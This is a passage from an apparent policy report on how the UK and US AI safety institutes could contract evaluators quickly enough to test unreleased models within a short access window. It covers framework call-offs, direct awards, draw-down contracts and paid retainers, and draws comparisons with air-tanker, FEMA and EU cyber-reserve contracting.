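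### Eighteen bids for one contract

A popular contest can create a lot of work. The £5 million partnership with Rethink Priorities UK drew 18 bids. The panel gave 70 per cent of the marks for quality, 20 per cent for price and 10 per cent for social value, meaning wider benefits such as local jobs, according to *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025) on Find a Tender, the government's website for larger contracts.

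The notice gives no bid deadline or invitation date, and there appears to be no public record of either, so outsiders cannot tell how long the competition took. Buyers send RM6200 invitations only to suppliers on the system, and the public usually learns of a competition after it is over.

If an urgent order drew 18 bids and three assessors each spent two hours on every bid, each assessor would need 36 hours, or about a working week. They would then have to meet and agree the scores. With quality worth 70 per cent, rejecting the expensive bids first wouldn't save much time. In the assumed window, the extra week would push the award into the third week and leave no time even for the evaluators to receive their accounts and instructions before reporting began.

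The institute could reduce the work by setting a strict page limit and asking only questions that separate specialists from general software companies. It must still invite every supplier that matches its filters.

### A full tender for comparison

In August 2024 DSIT ran an ordinary open tender for chemistry and biology evaluations, which offers a comparison with call-offs. It published the notice on 13 August and gave suppliers 31 days, until 13 September, to bid. It estimated the value at £950,000 for 12 months of work, with a possible six-month extension. The supplier would help calibrate automated graders, support human uplift studies and test whether models complied with harmful requests.

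The award notice for this tender, Find Tender's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), was published on 17 February 2025 and has the same procurement identifier as the August notice. Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*, a copy of the award notice on a commercial site that tracks public contracts, dates the award to about 10 February, a week before publication. The department therefore made the award roughly 150 days after the bid deadline and 181 days after the first notice.

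The contract may not match the original plan exactly. The award's title, "AISI ChemBio - LLM Benchmarking (Chem)", seems to single out chemistry, but its description covers both chemistry and biology and lists questions, grading rubrics and expert human scores for comparison with a model's. According to the original notice, the contract was not divided into lots, but the later description refers to "Lot 1". The department may have split the work or filled in a form differently.

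Bidding took up only 31 of the 181 days, or 17 per cent. If UK AISI had used RM6200 and allowed the ten-day minimum, it would have cut bidding by 21 days and could have skipped the ten-day standstill. The other 140 days or so went on scoring, approvals and any other delays. A call-off removes some of that work, because suppliers have already passed the basic checks, but the 103-day contracts show that the rest can still be slow.

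### NIST's order for cyber tests

NIST has used a further competition to buy AI evaluation work at least once. In 2025 it ordered "evaluation tasks for assessing cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models" from the contractor Analygence, to be carried out in Fulton, Maryland. According to HigherGov, a commercial database of US government contracts, the order was to run for one year from 1 September 2025 and had a maximum value of $2,095,338.

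NIST placed the order under its Cybersecurity and Privacy Support Services vehicle, a set of IDIQ contracts for more general security work. It gave the contractors on that vehicle a fair opportunity to compete and received two bids. By using existing contracts, NIST avoided the kind of competition that took 134 days for its chemistry and biology agreements. But HigherGov does not show when NIST asked for the bids, so the time saved is unknown.

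At that value, NIST would have had to tell every eligible contractor about the order and consider each offer it received. The order was well below the $10 million at which a losing bidder could make a general protest. NIST received only two bids, so its panel would have had much less work than UK AISI's panel did with 18, but NIST also had less choice.

The price was about a fifth of the testing centre's $10 million annual budget. NIST initially committed $813,700, or 39 per cent of the maximum. It pays Analygence by the hour, and HigherGov estimates that the order would support 13 full-time staff. Hourly payment suits work that changes as new models appear, because the centre can redirect the team's time within the order's scope without agreeing a new price. The order's title refers to developing tests, so the centre could not assume that the order also covered running them on an unreleased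 model.

NIST reserved the order for small businesses. US rules generally require a small business to operate for profit, so a non-profit evaluator such as METR could not have bid for it, even if it had held a place on the vehicle. METR could have taken part only as a subcontractor to a bidder.

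## Orders placed without a new competition

An institute can skip the second competition if the first one settled who would do the work and on what terms. It can then place a direct order, which gives one supplier on a vehicle a new contract or task order. Or it can use a draw-down contract, which is already in force and lets the buyer request pieces of work as needed. In the assumed 15-day window, either route can leave nine or ten working days for testing, compared with at most one under RM6200's bidding rules. UK AISI normally can't place direct orders under RM6200, but it could use RM6200 to award a draw-down contract before a model arrives.

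### Direct orders to one supplier

A UK framework with several suppliers allows direct orders only if it sets out the core terms of the call-off and an objective way to choose the supplier. According to the frameworks *Guidance*, the core terms include what the supplier must deliver, how it charges, and how the parties can change or end the contract. The buyer could choose by taxi rank, in which suppliers take orders in turn, or by ranking, in which the supplier with the best tender gets every order until it reaches a cap and the next supplier takes over.

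A taxi rank, which gives each order to the next supplier in line, works poorly for AI testing unless the suppliers are interchangeable. If the institute needs virologists, the next firm may specialise in hacking. A separate ranking for each field would work better. If each team's orders were capped at £600,000, the top biology team would get the first three £200,000 exercises and the second team would get the fourth. The framework should also provide for refusals, for example by passing the order to the next team if the first can't confirm its staff by the end of the day.

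*Call-off guidance* from NHS LPP, a health-service purchasing body, warns that direct orders do not suit large or complex requirements, because the framework's own terms have to be precise enough to meet the need. A biology red-team is complex work, but the institute can simplify the order by describing a standard exercise in the framework. The description would fix the number of specialist days, the subjects and the form of the report, so each order would only need to name the model.

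According to GCA's *Buy through award without competition*, a buyer should first confirm that its own organisation and the framework both allow orders without a new competition, then assess the suppliers against the framework's terms. The buyer must also check that the supplier has not since been barred from public contracts under the Act, and must publish an award notice. A standstill period is not compulsory, so an institute with its paperwork ready could sign within a day.

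When a contract vehicle has only one supplier, the buyer orders from that supplier directly. Under an EU framework contract with one contractor, the Commission awards each specific contract within the framework's terms and can ask the contractor in writing to add detail to its offer. In the US, agencies can place direct orders under a single-award indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract. They can also do so under a blanket purchase agreement (BPA) with one Schedule supplier, chosen after comparing several, but that supplier can decline an order.

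The UK Space Agency (UKSA, 2025) used a single-supplier arrangement for national security policy work, some of it classified. Before awarding each call-off, its staff check that the work package is in scope and that the legal grounds for using one supplier still apply. The agency published its first notice in September 2025 and its award notice 92 days later, which is too long to fit inside an access window.

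### American exceptions to fair opportunity

The codified FAR allows exceptions to the fair-opportunity duty under multiple-award IDIQ contracts, and three of them bear on AI testing:

- **Urgency.** The agency needs the service so urgently that giving every contractor a fair opportunity would cause unacceptable delay.
- **Only one capable source.** The work is so specialised that only one contractor on the vehicle can do it to the required quality.
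- **Logical follow-on.** The order follows from an earlier one under the same contract, and every contractor had a fair opportunity to win the earlier order.

The follow-on exception is probably the most useful because an institute can plan for it. The institute could hold a competition for a biology red-teaming exercise on one model, then place orders directly with the winner to repeat the exercise on later models. The contracting officer would have to record why each new order was a logical continuation, which would be harder to justify the more the work changed. For example, an order to write biology questions would be a poor basis for a later order to attack a model's safeguards.

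An agency would find it harder to show that only one contractor could do the work. If it chose five biology evaluators for the vehicle, it presumably thought all five could do biology tests. It would need a more specific reason, such as a test that requires experience with a class of toxin that only one team has worked with.

The FAR also lets an agency place an order without competition to meet a contractor's guaranteed minimum. If five contractors each had a minimum of $250,000, the agency could order one red-team exercise from each this way. The orders would total $1.25 million, an eighth of the NIST centre's $10 million budget, so the centre could probably afford them for one or two contractors at most.

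For a $250,000 order, the officer only has to document the reason for the exception. An order above $350,000 requires a formal justification and approval, and the officer usually has to publish the justification afterwards.

### Whether a foreseeable need can be urgent

UK law allows a buyer with an urgent need to award a separate contract outside the framework, directly to any supplier, but it does not treat urgency as a reason to skip competition under the framework itself. The direct-award *Guidance* explains that, for such an award, the urgency must be extreme and unavoidable. The buyer must not have caused it or been able to foresee it, and must have too little time even for a shortened tender.

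The assumed biology red-team meets the time condition. An urgent tender still needs ten days for bids and then a standstill of eight working days. Even if the institute advertised on the first Monday and scored the bids in a day, it could not sign until the fourth week, after the window had closed.

The difficulty is that the institute could foresee the need for testing. It had known for months that some model would come and that testing it would require biologists. It could argue that it did not know which model would arrive or when, and that the developer chose the date. But a rival supplier could point to the framework that DSIT proposed in January 2025, which covered chemistry, biology and attacks on safeguards, and which DSIT had planned in enough detail to value at £19.5 million.

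According to the guidance, a buyer cannot claim unavoidable urgency if it left too little time to replace an existing contract. An institute that waited for a model before looking for testers would be in a similar position. Urgency is therefore a weak basis for ordering routine pre-release tests without a new competition, however short the access window.

It would be stronger if the need were new. Suppose the testers discover in the first week that a model gives unexpected help with a toxin outside their expertise. The institute could reasonably say it had not foreseen needing a specialist in that toxin. The guidance gives the example of a buyer that unexpectedly finds contamination on a site and has to remove it at once. The institute could buy only what it strictly needed to deal with the discovery, perhaps a few days of the specialist's time, and not a year of further tests.

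Section 42 of the Procurement Act 2023 also lets ministers make regulations that allow direct awards to protect life, health or public safety, even in a foreseeable emergency. The government expects to use this power rarely, so an institute could not rely on it unless the regulations were already in place.

The American exception to fair opportunity is worded more loosely. It applies when giving contractors that opportunity would cause unacceptable delay, and it does not expressly require that the agency failed to foresee the need. Even so, it adds little for a $250,000 order, because the officer can already choose a contractor within a day using information on file, which is hardly an unacceptable delay.

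CAISI's five chemistry and biology agreements fall under different rules because they are basic ordering agreements (BOAs). For orders above $350,000, the general competition rules expressly bar an agency from citing its own lack of planning to justify buying without competition. For orders up to that amount, the contracting officer may approach one supplier if she decides that only one is reasonably available, and urgency can be a reason for deciding so. She could email all five suppliers on the first morning and ask who could start that week. If only one could, the replies would give her a record to support a direct order.

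### Direct awards outside a vehicle

A UK buyer can also award a contract directly when only one supplier can do the work. UK AISI used this ground when it paid SaferAI, a non-profit, £63,543 to review its methods for assessing risk, according to an October 2025 notice from DSIT. The law firm Burges Salmon found in *Procurement Act 2023* that direct awards made up about a fifth of advertised procurements in roughly the first six months of the new regime, generally for relatively low values.

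Under the Act, the buyer publishes a transparency notice giving its reasons, then an award notice, and can publish both on the same day. It must then wait eight working days before signing, unless the award is urgent or another exception applies. DSIT announced a £10.5 million direct award to the National Physical Laboratory on 7 January in *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). It published the award notice 31 minutes later and gave 19 January as the earliest signing date.

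The notices for a direct award for UK AISI in June 2026 were further apart. DSIT gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue security and programme support at the institute because, it said, the work needed "immediate continuity" (DSIT, 2026). The department published its transparency notice on Tuesday 16 June and its award notice the following Monday, the fifth working day. If an exception to the waiting period applied, it could have signed the contract that afternoon. Otherwise, the earliest it could have signed was 2 July, the thirteenth working day. Either is possible, because the department's summary of the purchase does not give the legal ground for the award.

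Avella was already working at the institute, so the case is a poor guide to hiring a new team. DSIT did not have to find Avella's staff, who presumably had accounts and knew the work. A direct award to an unfamiliar biology team would probably need more preparation before the first notice.

A buyer can also plan for repeated direct awards. *Using Your Procurement as an Enabler for Future Direct Awards* (2026), a discussion paper from the Government Commercial Function, the civil service's procurement profession, explains that a buyer may award similar work to the same supplier for five years after a competition. The buyer must have stated that intention in the original tender documents, and cannot use this route for call-offs under a framework. UK AISI could therefore hold a full tender for one red-team exercise and award later exercises directly, but each award would again require the notices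 and the standstill.

### Draw-down contracts

A draw-down contract avoids those steps because the buyer makes no new award. The supplier has already agreed to do the work, and the buyer uses each request to specify the next task.

UK AISI has a contract of this kind for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a computer system to find its weaknesses. The institute held one competition to cover what could be dozens of tests. According to DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024), it wanted a partner to test up to 20 applications a year "on an ad hoc basis". Fourteen suppliers bid through Cyber Security Services 3, another central purchasing arrangement, and Arcanum Information Security won the £150,000 contract.

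The £5 million Prolific contract, for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, has a similar structure. DSIT (2025) expected most of the impact studies to have about 1,000 participants but allowed for 400 to 25,000, with tasks lasting 10 to 90 minutes. If the institute ran all the planned studies, the contract would pay an average of £83,000 to £125,000 per study.

Neither contract's terms cover testing an unreleased model at short notice. Arcanum tests the security of applications, and Prolific supplies participants for studies that someone else designs and analyses. Neither award notice sets a deadline for starting work after a request, although the full contracts may. The table compares what the notices specify with what a contract for biology red-teaming would need. The figures in the last column are illustrative.

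| Term | Penetration testing | Prolific | Biology red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One application | One human study | One exercise of up to 160 specialist days |
| Volume | Up to 20 a year | About 40 to 60 studies | Up to four a year, two at once |
| Standard | CHECK, the government's scheme for penetration testers | Numbers and lengths of studies | A written protocol and minimum qualifications |
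| Value | £150,000 in total | £5 million in total | Agreed day rates, £200,000 an exercise |
| Start after a request | Not in the notice | Not in the notice | Within two working days |
| Report | Not in the notice | Not applicable | First findings three days before access ends |

A requirement to start within two working days is of little use unless the contract also names the people or skills it applies to. Otherwise the supplier could meet the deadline with two junior analysts and send its virologists a fortnight later. The contract should name acceptable substitutes for the most important specialists and let the institute use another supplier if the first can't provide a team.

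Developers also move their release dates. A model due on Monday may arrive on Thursday or not at all, so the contract has to specify how late the institute can postpone an exercise and what it pays for doing so. Suppliers probably would not promise to start within two days unless they were paid to stay available.

Four exercises a year for three years would cost £2.4 million at £200,000 each, about half the value of UK AISI's contract with Prolific. UK AISI could award such a contract through RM6200 under the existing rules. It would still have to allow ten days for bids, but only once, when no model was waiting to be tested. The institute already manages some work in a similar way. Its chemistry and biology contract provides for detailed guidance on each deliverable, according to Find a Tender, so the supplier did not need every instruction when it bid.

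### Buying through an intermediary

An institute can also pay one company to commission work from many evaluators, as UK AISI did when it hired Smarter Society for £2.3 million to administer its evaluation fund. According to Contracts Finder, the procurement was valued at up to £5.3 million.

A private intermediary generally doesn't have to hold a public tender for each evaluation it commissions. If it keeps a list of willing evaluators and standard terms for them, it might place an order faster than the institute could.

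The institute may not be free to tell the intermediary whom to hire. Under section 25 of the Procurement Act 2023, a buyer can require a supplier to subcontract to a named organisation only if the buyer could lawfully have given that organisation a direct award. Without this rule, an institute could use an intermediary to avoid competition. The institute can set the qualifications for the work, but the intermediary normally has to choose the evaluator.

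Smarter Society's contract lasted just over five months and was for evaluations to add to the institute's collection, so it mostly paid for building tests. It provides no evidence on how quickly an intermediary could assemble a red team. Using an intermediary could even slow the start, since both it and the evaluator would need to agree confidentiality terms before anyone saw the model.

### Enlarging an existing contract

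If a suitable evaluator is already under contract, the institute may be able to add a test to that contract. DSIT, UK AISI's parent department, enlarged a contract for human red-teaming, the purchase that most resembles the assumed case. According to DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, the contract went to Turing Innovations, the trading arm of the Alan Turing Institute. DSIT awarded it in March 2024 without a competition, on the ground that, for technical reasons, no other company could supply the service.

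The contract was originally below the threshold for a notice on Find a Tender, which was £139,688 for central government at the time. A variation raised its value to £160,750, an increase of at least £21,000, and the department then published a notice. The notice does not say what the extra money paid for.

In another variation, DSIT raised the value of a contract from £195,434 to £293,151, an increase of exactly 50 per cent, according to its *Amendment to Cyber, Safeguards and Advisory work FTS notice* (2024). The 2015 regulations cap some changes at 50 per cent, according to Procurement Portal's *Contract Changes under the Procurement Act 2023*. DSIT may have raised the value as far as one of these caps allowed, but the notice does not identify the legal ground for the change or name UK AISI as the customer.

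For contracts under the 2023 Act, the contract-modifications *Guidance* lists ten grounds for a change. Few of them would help with the biology red-team:

- Small changes can add up to 10 per cent of the contract's value, but together they must stay below the procurement threshold. A £200,000 exercise is too large, whatever the size of the contract.
- Unforeseeable circumstances can justify an increase of up to 50 per cent. An institute that exists to test new models would struggle to call a new model unforeseeable.
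- Urgency has no cap on value, but the need must pass the same strict test as an urgent direct award.
- A "known risk" can justify up to 50 per cent if the buyer named the risk in the original notice and could not deal with it in the contract.

The known-risk ground does not cover the arrival of new models, even though the institute knows they will arrive. It is meant for events that stop the supplier from performing the contract satisfactorily, and a new model does not stop the supplier from finishing an earlier test. For a call-off, the buyer must also have named the risk in the notice for the framework itself, according to the Government Commercial Function's *Permitted Contract Modifications and the Materialisation of a Known Risk* (2026). The ground is also ruled out because the institute could have provided for new models in the original contract.

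The best approach is to include the extra tests as an option from the start. The Act permits a change of any value if the contract and the original notice unambiguously provide for it and the contract's overall nature stays the same. *The Public Contracts Regulations 2015*, which still govern RM6200 contracts, have a similar rule for "clear, precise and unequivocal review clauses". A clause allowing "further work as required" would be too vague. One that allowed up to four more biology red-teams, at stated rates and on models the institute would choose later, should be much safer.

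Under the 2023 Act, a buyer must normally publish a notice before changing a contract. Section 75 exempts most changes that alter the contract's value by 10 per cent or less, according to the text reproduced by Kent County Council. An institute could therefore add a £200,000 testing exercise to a £2 million contract without a notice, provided it had a legal ground for the change.

### The 15-day window without a contest

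The table shows how these routes fit the assumed window, allowing two days for accounts and instructions and three for reporting. As before, the institute has no advance notice but has prepared its documents and secured the money.

| Route | Working days to order | Working days left for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Draw-down request on the first morning | 0 | 10 |
| Direct call-off under a UK framework | 1 | 9 |
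| US single-award IDIQ task order | 1 | 9 |
| UK direct award, urgency accepted | 1 | 9 |
| UK direct award, both notices on the first day, with standstill | 8 | 2 |
| Avella timetable, no standstill | 5 | 5 |
| Avella timetable, with standstill | 12 | 0 |

A draw-down contract is only one day faster than a direct order, and that advantage disappears if the supplier needs three days to assemble its team. It is also more private because a request under an existing contract requires no new award notice. A direct call-off normally requires an award notice, and a direct award outside a framework also requires a transparency notice.

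Eight working days' notice from the developer would make the slower routes workable, because the institute could complete the standstill before access began and use all ten days for testing. It would have to settle the contract before publishing the award notice, since a material change afterwards would mean publishing the notice again and restarting the standstill.

### Price and variety with one supplier

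The main objection to these routes is that a supplier with no rival for an order has less reason to keep its price down. Agreed day rates help only partly, because the supplier still estimates the number of days. If it claims that a 160-day exercise needs 200 days, the price rises from £200,000 to £250,000. The original competition may also have put little pressure on the price. Only two suppliers bid for Prolific's contract, compared with fourteen for the penetration-testing contract.

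A buyer can also become dependent on a supplier. DSIT had already given Avella a direct award worth £98,736 in October 2025 so that Avella could pass on its cyber security expertise to a permanent member of staff. DSIT (2025) records the purchase as a continuation of service. According to Stotles' *Service of a cyber security expert*, the department justified an award to Avella that month by saying that a different supplier's work would be incompatible with the existing service. That argument becomes easier to make the longer a supplier stays. The October records do not link the work to UK AISI.

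In AI testing, the loss of variety among test teams may matter more than the effect on price. Red-teamers rely on judgement, and a team that favours one way of getting round safeguards may miss the same weakness in every model. Using the same team repeatedly makes results easier to compare across models, but if the team keeps missing the same weakness, every model could look safer than it is.

An institute can address much of this by running several draw-down contracts at once. It could split the £2.4 million into three contracts of £800,000, each large enough for four exercises, and send more work to the teams that performed well. It could also give two teams the same model for 80 specialist days each. If both found the same weaknesses, the institute could be more confident that few remained. If they found very different ones, that would suggest both teams had missed a lot.

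Each contract would need its own managers, and some suppliers might charge more because their income would be less certain. The institute would also need a written rule for dividing the work where the contracts overlap, to avoid complaints of favouritism.

In the US, parallel IDIQ contracts for the same work would normally bring back the duty to give every contractor a fair opportunity. An agency could avoid that duty by giving each contractor a separate field, or it could compete two or three task orders in advance and direct the work under each as models arrived.

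## Paying evaluators to stay available

An institute can place an order on the first morning of access and still wait weeks for specialists who are busy with other work. To avoid this, it can pay them a retainer to keep time free. At £1,250 a day, keeping four specialists free for 12 weeks a year would cost up to £300,000. American and British rules on public money seem to allow retainers, as long as the institute pays for availability after the supplier has provided it. It is harder to show that a small institute would use the team often enough to justify the cost.

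### What a retainer buys

A retainer pays a supplier to keep staff or capacity available for a stated period, whether or not the buyer orders any work. A place on a framework or purchasing system gives the supplier agreed terms and a chance to compete, but no reason to keep anyone available.

A guaranteed minimum also provides less than a retainer, because it pays for an amount of work without reserving anyone for a particular date. An IDIQ contractor must perform the orders it receives, but unless the contract sets a start time and names the staff, the contractor can send whoever is free.

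Prepaid hours are a block of work that the buyer pays for in advance. If an institute buys 200 hours in January and asks for them in June, the supplier may reply that its virologists are not free until August.

The US Department of the Interior has hired firefighting aircraft with and without a retainer. GAO's *Western Pilot Service; Aerial Timber Applicators, Inc.; Evergreen Flying Services, Inc* (2018) describes two competitions that the department opened in 2016 for small air tankers, which drop retardant on wildfires. Under "exclusive-use" contracts, the department would reserve 33 aircraft for overlapping periods of 100 days between May and September, paying a fee for the whole period plus an hourly rate for flight time. Under on-call contracts, it would pay only for the time an aircraft spent on a mission, and the firms could decline the work.

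The department planned for up to $185 million of exclusive use and $110 million of on-call work over five years. It called the exclusive-use group its "base organization" and the on-call group its "surge capability". In these terms, a framework for AI testing provides only surge capability, and the institute would have to pay for a base organization as well if it wanted one.

### What it costs to keep four specialists ready

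If UK AISI retained four biology specialists for 12 weeks a year each, it would have 240 specialist days. Each red-team exercise would occupy all four for the assumed three-week access window, using 60 specialist days, so four exercises would use all the retained time.

The cost depends on what the supplier charges for idle days. Let d be the day rate, H the days held, U the days used, and f the fraction of the day rate that the institute pays for an idle day. The annual cost is:

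C = d × (U + f × (H − U))

If people on standby cannot do other paid work, the supplier will want the full rate, so f is 1. If they can do other work and drop it at short notice, the supplier may accept less. The table uses an illustrative standby rate of 40 per cent.

| Exercises in the year | Idle days | Total at full pay | Per exercise | Total at 40% standby pay | Per exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
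| None | 240 | £300,000 | – | £120,000 | – |
| One | 180 | £300,000 | £300,000 | £165,000 | £165,000 |
| Two | 120 | £300,000 | £150,000 | £210,000 | £105,000 |
| Four | 0 | £300,000 | £75,000 | £300,000 | £75,000 |

The assumed £200,000 exercise takes 160 specialist days. Four retained specialists would supply 60 of them, and the supplier would have to find the other 100 elsewhere. Retaining a full team of ten for the same 12 weeks would cost £750,000 at full pay. For the American centre, retaining four specialists at an equivalent rate would cost about $375,000, or 3.75 per cent of its annual budget.

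A supplier without a retainer may charge more for each day it works. Wildfire Today's *The cost per gallon of dropping retardant* reports that in 2017 the average daily rate for large federal air tankers was 54 per cent higher on call than on exclusive-use contracts. With the same mark-up, on-call testers would cost £1,925 a day. Two exercises would then cost £231,000, which is less than the full-pay retainer, and three would cost £346,500, which is more. The comparison is only a rough guide because virologists, unlike aircraft, can usually do other useful work while they wait.

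The case for a retainer also depends on how often the specialists would have been busy without one. At the 40 per cent rate, the institute pays £90,000 for idle days in a year with one exercise. If there was an even chance that the team would otherwise have been unavailable, the institute is in effect paying £180,000 for each exercise that could not have happened without the retainer, on top of the price of the exercise. If the team would have been free nine times in ten, the figure is £900,000. UK AISI could estimate how often teams would be unavailable with little effort by asking its suppliers every month who could start within two days.

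The institute also has to reserve the right 12 weeks. The Interior Department could reserve aircraft from May to September because wildfires are seasonal, but models can be released at any time of year. If the institute fixed its 12 weeks in advance and a model was equally likely to arrive in any week, access would begin in a reserved week only 23 per cent of the time.

A supplier could solve this by promising any four specialists at any time of year, but that would cost £1.3 million at full pay. It would be cheaper to let the institute choose three-week blocks, with a month's notice, as developers signal their plans, though this would still miss models that arrive without warning. A larger supplier could perhaps rotate the duty among a dozen people, so that only four at a time need to be ready to drop their other work.

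### American rules on paying for readiness

When a US agency signs an IDIQ contract, it owes the guaranteed minimum from that day, so 31 U.S.C. 1501(a) requires it to record the whole minimum against its budget at once. GAO's *Interagency Agreements* (2007) concerns a contract with a $1 million minimum that the Interior Department signed for the Department of Defense in 2003. The two departments charged only $45,000 of the minimum to 2003 funds. GAO told them to charge the other $955,000 to 2003 funds too, and warned that they might have broken the Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from committing more than Congress has provided.

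FAR 16.504 allows a small minimum, as long as it is more than nominal. In *Library of Congress* (2009), GAO accepted a $500 minimum for contracts with no reliable record of past use, and noted that it had earlier approved a $2,500 minimum in a travel contract with a maximum order of $150 million. A $10,000 minimum for AI testers would therefore probably be lawful, but it would buy only about six specialist days, far too few to persuade a supplier to keep a team available.

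A larger minimum raises a different problem, because under 31 U.S.C. 1502(a) an agency can use a year's appropriation only for a real need of that year. GAO's *U.S. Small Business Administration* (2011) describes a breach of this rule. On 21 September 2009, nine days before its financial year ended, the Small Business Administration signed a computer contract with a minimum of $290,000. A week later it raised the minimum to $1,315,000, but it placed no orders until the next financial year. Its contracting staff believed that money committed to an IDIQ contract stayed available for the life of the contract.

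An AI institute with annual money could make the same mistake by using what is left in September to guarantee tests of models it expects in spring. A retainer that starts in September is probably safer, because the service is availability and the supplier begins providing it immediately. A separate statute, 41 U.S.C. 3902, lets agencies pay for up to a year of a continuing service with money from the fiscal year in which the service starts. The rule may matter less to the NIST centre, since Congress has usually let NIST keep its main research appropriation until it is spent.

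The law is much more restrictive about prepaid hours. With some exceptions, *31 USC 3324* bars the government from paying more than the value of the service it has already received, so an agency generally could not pay in January for work in June. It could instead pay a retainer at the end of each month, after the supplier has kept its people free for that month.

The air tanker case shows that agencies pay contractors to stay ready, though the availability fee was not in dispute. It also shows why an institute should decide early whether it wants a retainer. After protests from losing bidders, the Interior Department cancelled its exclusive-use competition and had only on-call contracts for the 2017 fire season. Four contractors protested when it tried to use those contracts to order aircraft for guaranteed periods of 75 to 100 days at 21 locations.

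GAO upheld the protests because the firms could not have expected such orders when they bid. Both services used the same aircraft on the same fires, but an owner who can refuse each job makes a very different commitment from one who must keep a plane at one airfield all summer. The department had also bought the two services separately for decades. NIST could face a similar objection if it tried to turn its agreements for chemistry and biology work "on an as needed basis" into retainers. A new contract should mention paid standby from the start.

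### British rules on paying for readiness

UK public bodies follow *Managing Public Money*, HM Treasury's spending manual, last updated in August 2026. Officials have a duty to use public money responsibly, so UK AISI would have to show that the retainer was worth its cost. A record of tests it had lost or shortened because nobody was free would be good evidence. Without one, a finance officer could reasonably ask why the institute should pay £120,000 to £300,000 for a year in which it might run no exercises.

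The Treasury has long treated payment in advance as exceptional. The Scottish Government's equivalent guidance, *Annex 2*, allows it only if the buyer has a good value-for-money case, such as a price discount that matches the value of having the money early. The buyer must also analyse the risk and check the supplier. UK AISI is not subject to the Scottish manual, but it would probably need a similar case to prepay for a block of hours.

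A retainer is easier to defend, because earlier editions of the Treasury's manual did not count a payment at the start of a service contract as an advance payment if the buyer could call on the service from that date. A retained red team fits that description fairly well. UK AISI could still avoid the question by paying monthly in arrears, as an American agency would.

Departments need the Treasury's approval before committing to some kinds of unusual spending. HM Treasury's *Delegated Authority Guidance* sets criteria for certain kinds of transaction and requires departments to submit any that fail them. Officials who are unsure whether a retainer needs approval should ask when they set it up, because an answer during the access window would come too late.

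A procurement vehicle with no guaranteed volume of work, such as RM6200, is not enough by itself to keep evaluators available. UK AISI would have to award a separate contract through it, such as a draw-down contract with a firm fee for availability.

### Why evaluators may be busy

Only a few organisations do this work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes them as small and mostly non-profit, and names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among them. In two months they went from being little known to being one of the industry's main responses to public alarm.

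Developers will compete with governments for these groups. NPR reported that on 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". METR already has a team working inside Anthropic, and both METR and Apollo have signed agreements with OpenAI. These long commitments occupy the senior people whom a government would want in an emergency.

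Biology has an even clearer bottleneck. SecureBio holds one of NIST's five chemistry and biology agreements, belongs to the consortium that tests for the EU AI Office, and works with Anthropic. If one new model worried all three, they could easily ask for the same virologists in the same week. SecureBio's place on two government contracts shows that it is qualified but gives little indication of whether it would be available.

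Funding limits how fast evaluators can grow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators needed a viable business model and asked who would pay for their work. NPR reported an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, as well as possible conflicts of interest. A government retainer would give an evaluator some income that no developer could withdraw. If the retainer lasted several years, the evaluator could rely on it to hire staff, which it could not do with uncertain orders.

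The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund them independently. The federation argues that claims about the safety of AI systems now rely on tests by the companies or by vendors they have chosen. A clearinghouse might increase the supply of testers more than any one institute's retainer could, but it would not secure a team for a given week unless its funding required evaluators to be available.

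Release delays add to the evaluator's risk. If a delay as long as GPT-5.6's happened before access began, a team of four that had kept its diary clear would lose seven working days, worth £35,000 at the assumed rate. A small non-profit that has turned down other work cannot absorb many such losses. Unless the institute pays for them, the evaluator has good reason to prefer a developer's steady contract.

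### Advance contracts in the 2017 hurricanes

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has far more experience with contracts for events with no fixed date. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress required it to set up contracts in advance for goods and services it was likely to need in a disaster. The largest test of these contracts came in 2017, with Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria and the California wildfires.

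FEMA and the US Army Corps of Engineers used these advance contracts to buy $4.5 billion of goods and services, according to GAO's *2017 Disaster Contracting* (2018). GAO's *Disaster Contracting* (2019) puts FEMA's share at about $2.9 billion and reports that FEMA spent another $1.6 billion through contracts it set up after the disasters. Advance contracts could evidently handle large orders at short notice, but FEMA still had to use post-disaster contracts for more than a third of its spending, even though it had a legal duty to prepare.

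The failures were mostly in how officials used the contracts. GAO found that FEMA's guidance on advance contracts was unclear and that FEMA gave inconsistent information, which could hinder its efforts to help state and local governments use them. FEMA's strategy for the contracts was also out of date. In May 2019, GAO told Congress that FEMA still faced challenges in using contracts for disaster response and recovery.

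An AI institute could have the same trouble on a smaller scale. If the only official who understands the contract is on leave when a model arrives, the evaluators may sit idle while a colleague works out how to request them. An annual rehearsal on a public model would expose such problems cheaply.

FEMA's record is less informative about retainers, because an advance contract mainly settles suppliers and terms, and most of the $4.5 billion paid for things that FEMA ordered and received. Many of those things, such as meals and tarpaulins, can be stored in a warehouse, and one firm's tarpaulin will usually do as well as another's. A buyer of AI testing can't stockpile a virologist's judgement, and a substitute may miss what the first choice would have found. Still, both FEMA and the buyer of AI testing know roughly what they will need but have little idea when.

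### The EU's reserve of incident responders

Cyber security is a closer comparison because the buyer pays for expert time. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is a pool of private companies that help member states, EU institutions and some associated countries deal with serious cyber incidents. In August 2025, the European Commission agreed to contribute €36 million to the reserve and have ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, run it (European Commission, *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025).

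The companies commit expert days in advance. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* explains that the contracts let ENISA convert any days not used for incidents into other services. These include training, exercises, security assessments and risk monitoring, according to ENISA's *Does the EU Cybersecurity Reserve only provide incident response*.

The Cyber Solidarity Act, the law behind the Reserve, requires the administrators to answer a member state's request for help within 48 hours. The deadline covers only the decision on the request, so the experts may start later. Two days spent on a decision would use up a fifth of the ten days available for testing in the assumed access window. An institute that runs its own retainer has no other countries' requests to weigh, so it should be able to decide within hours.

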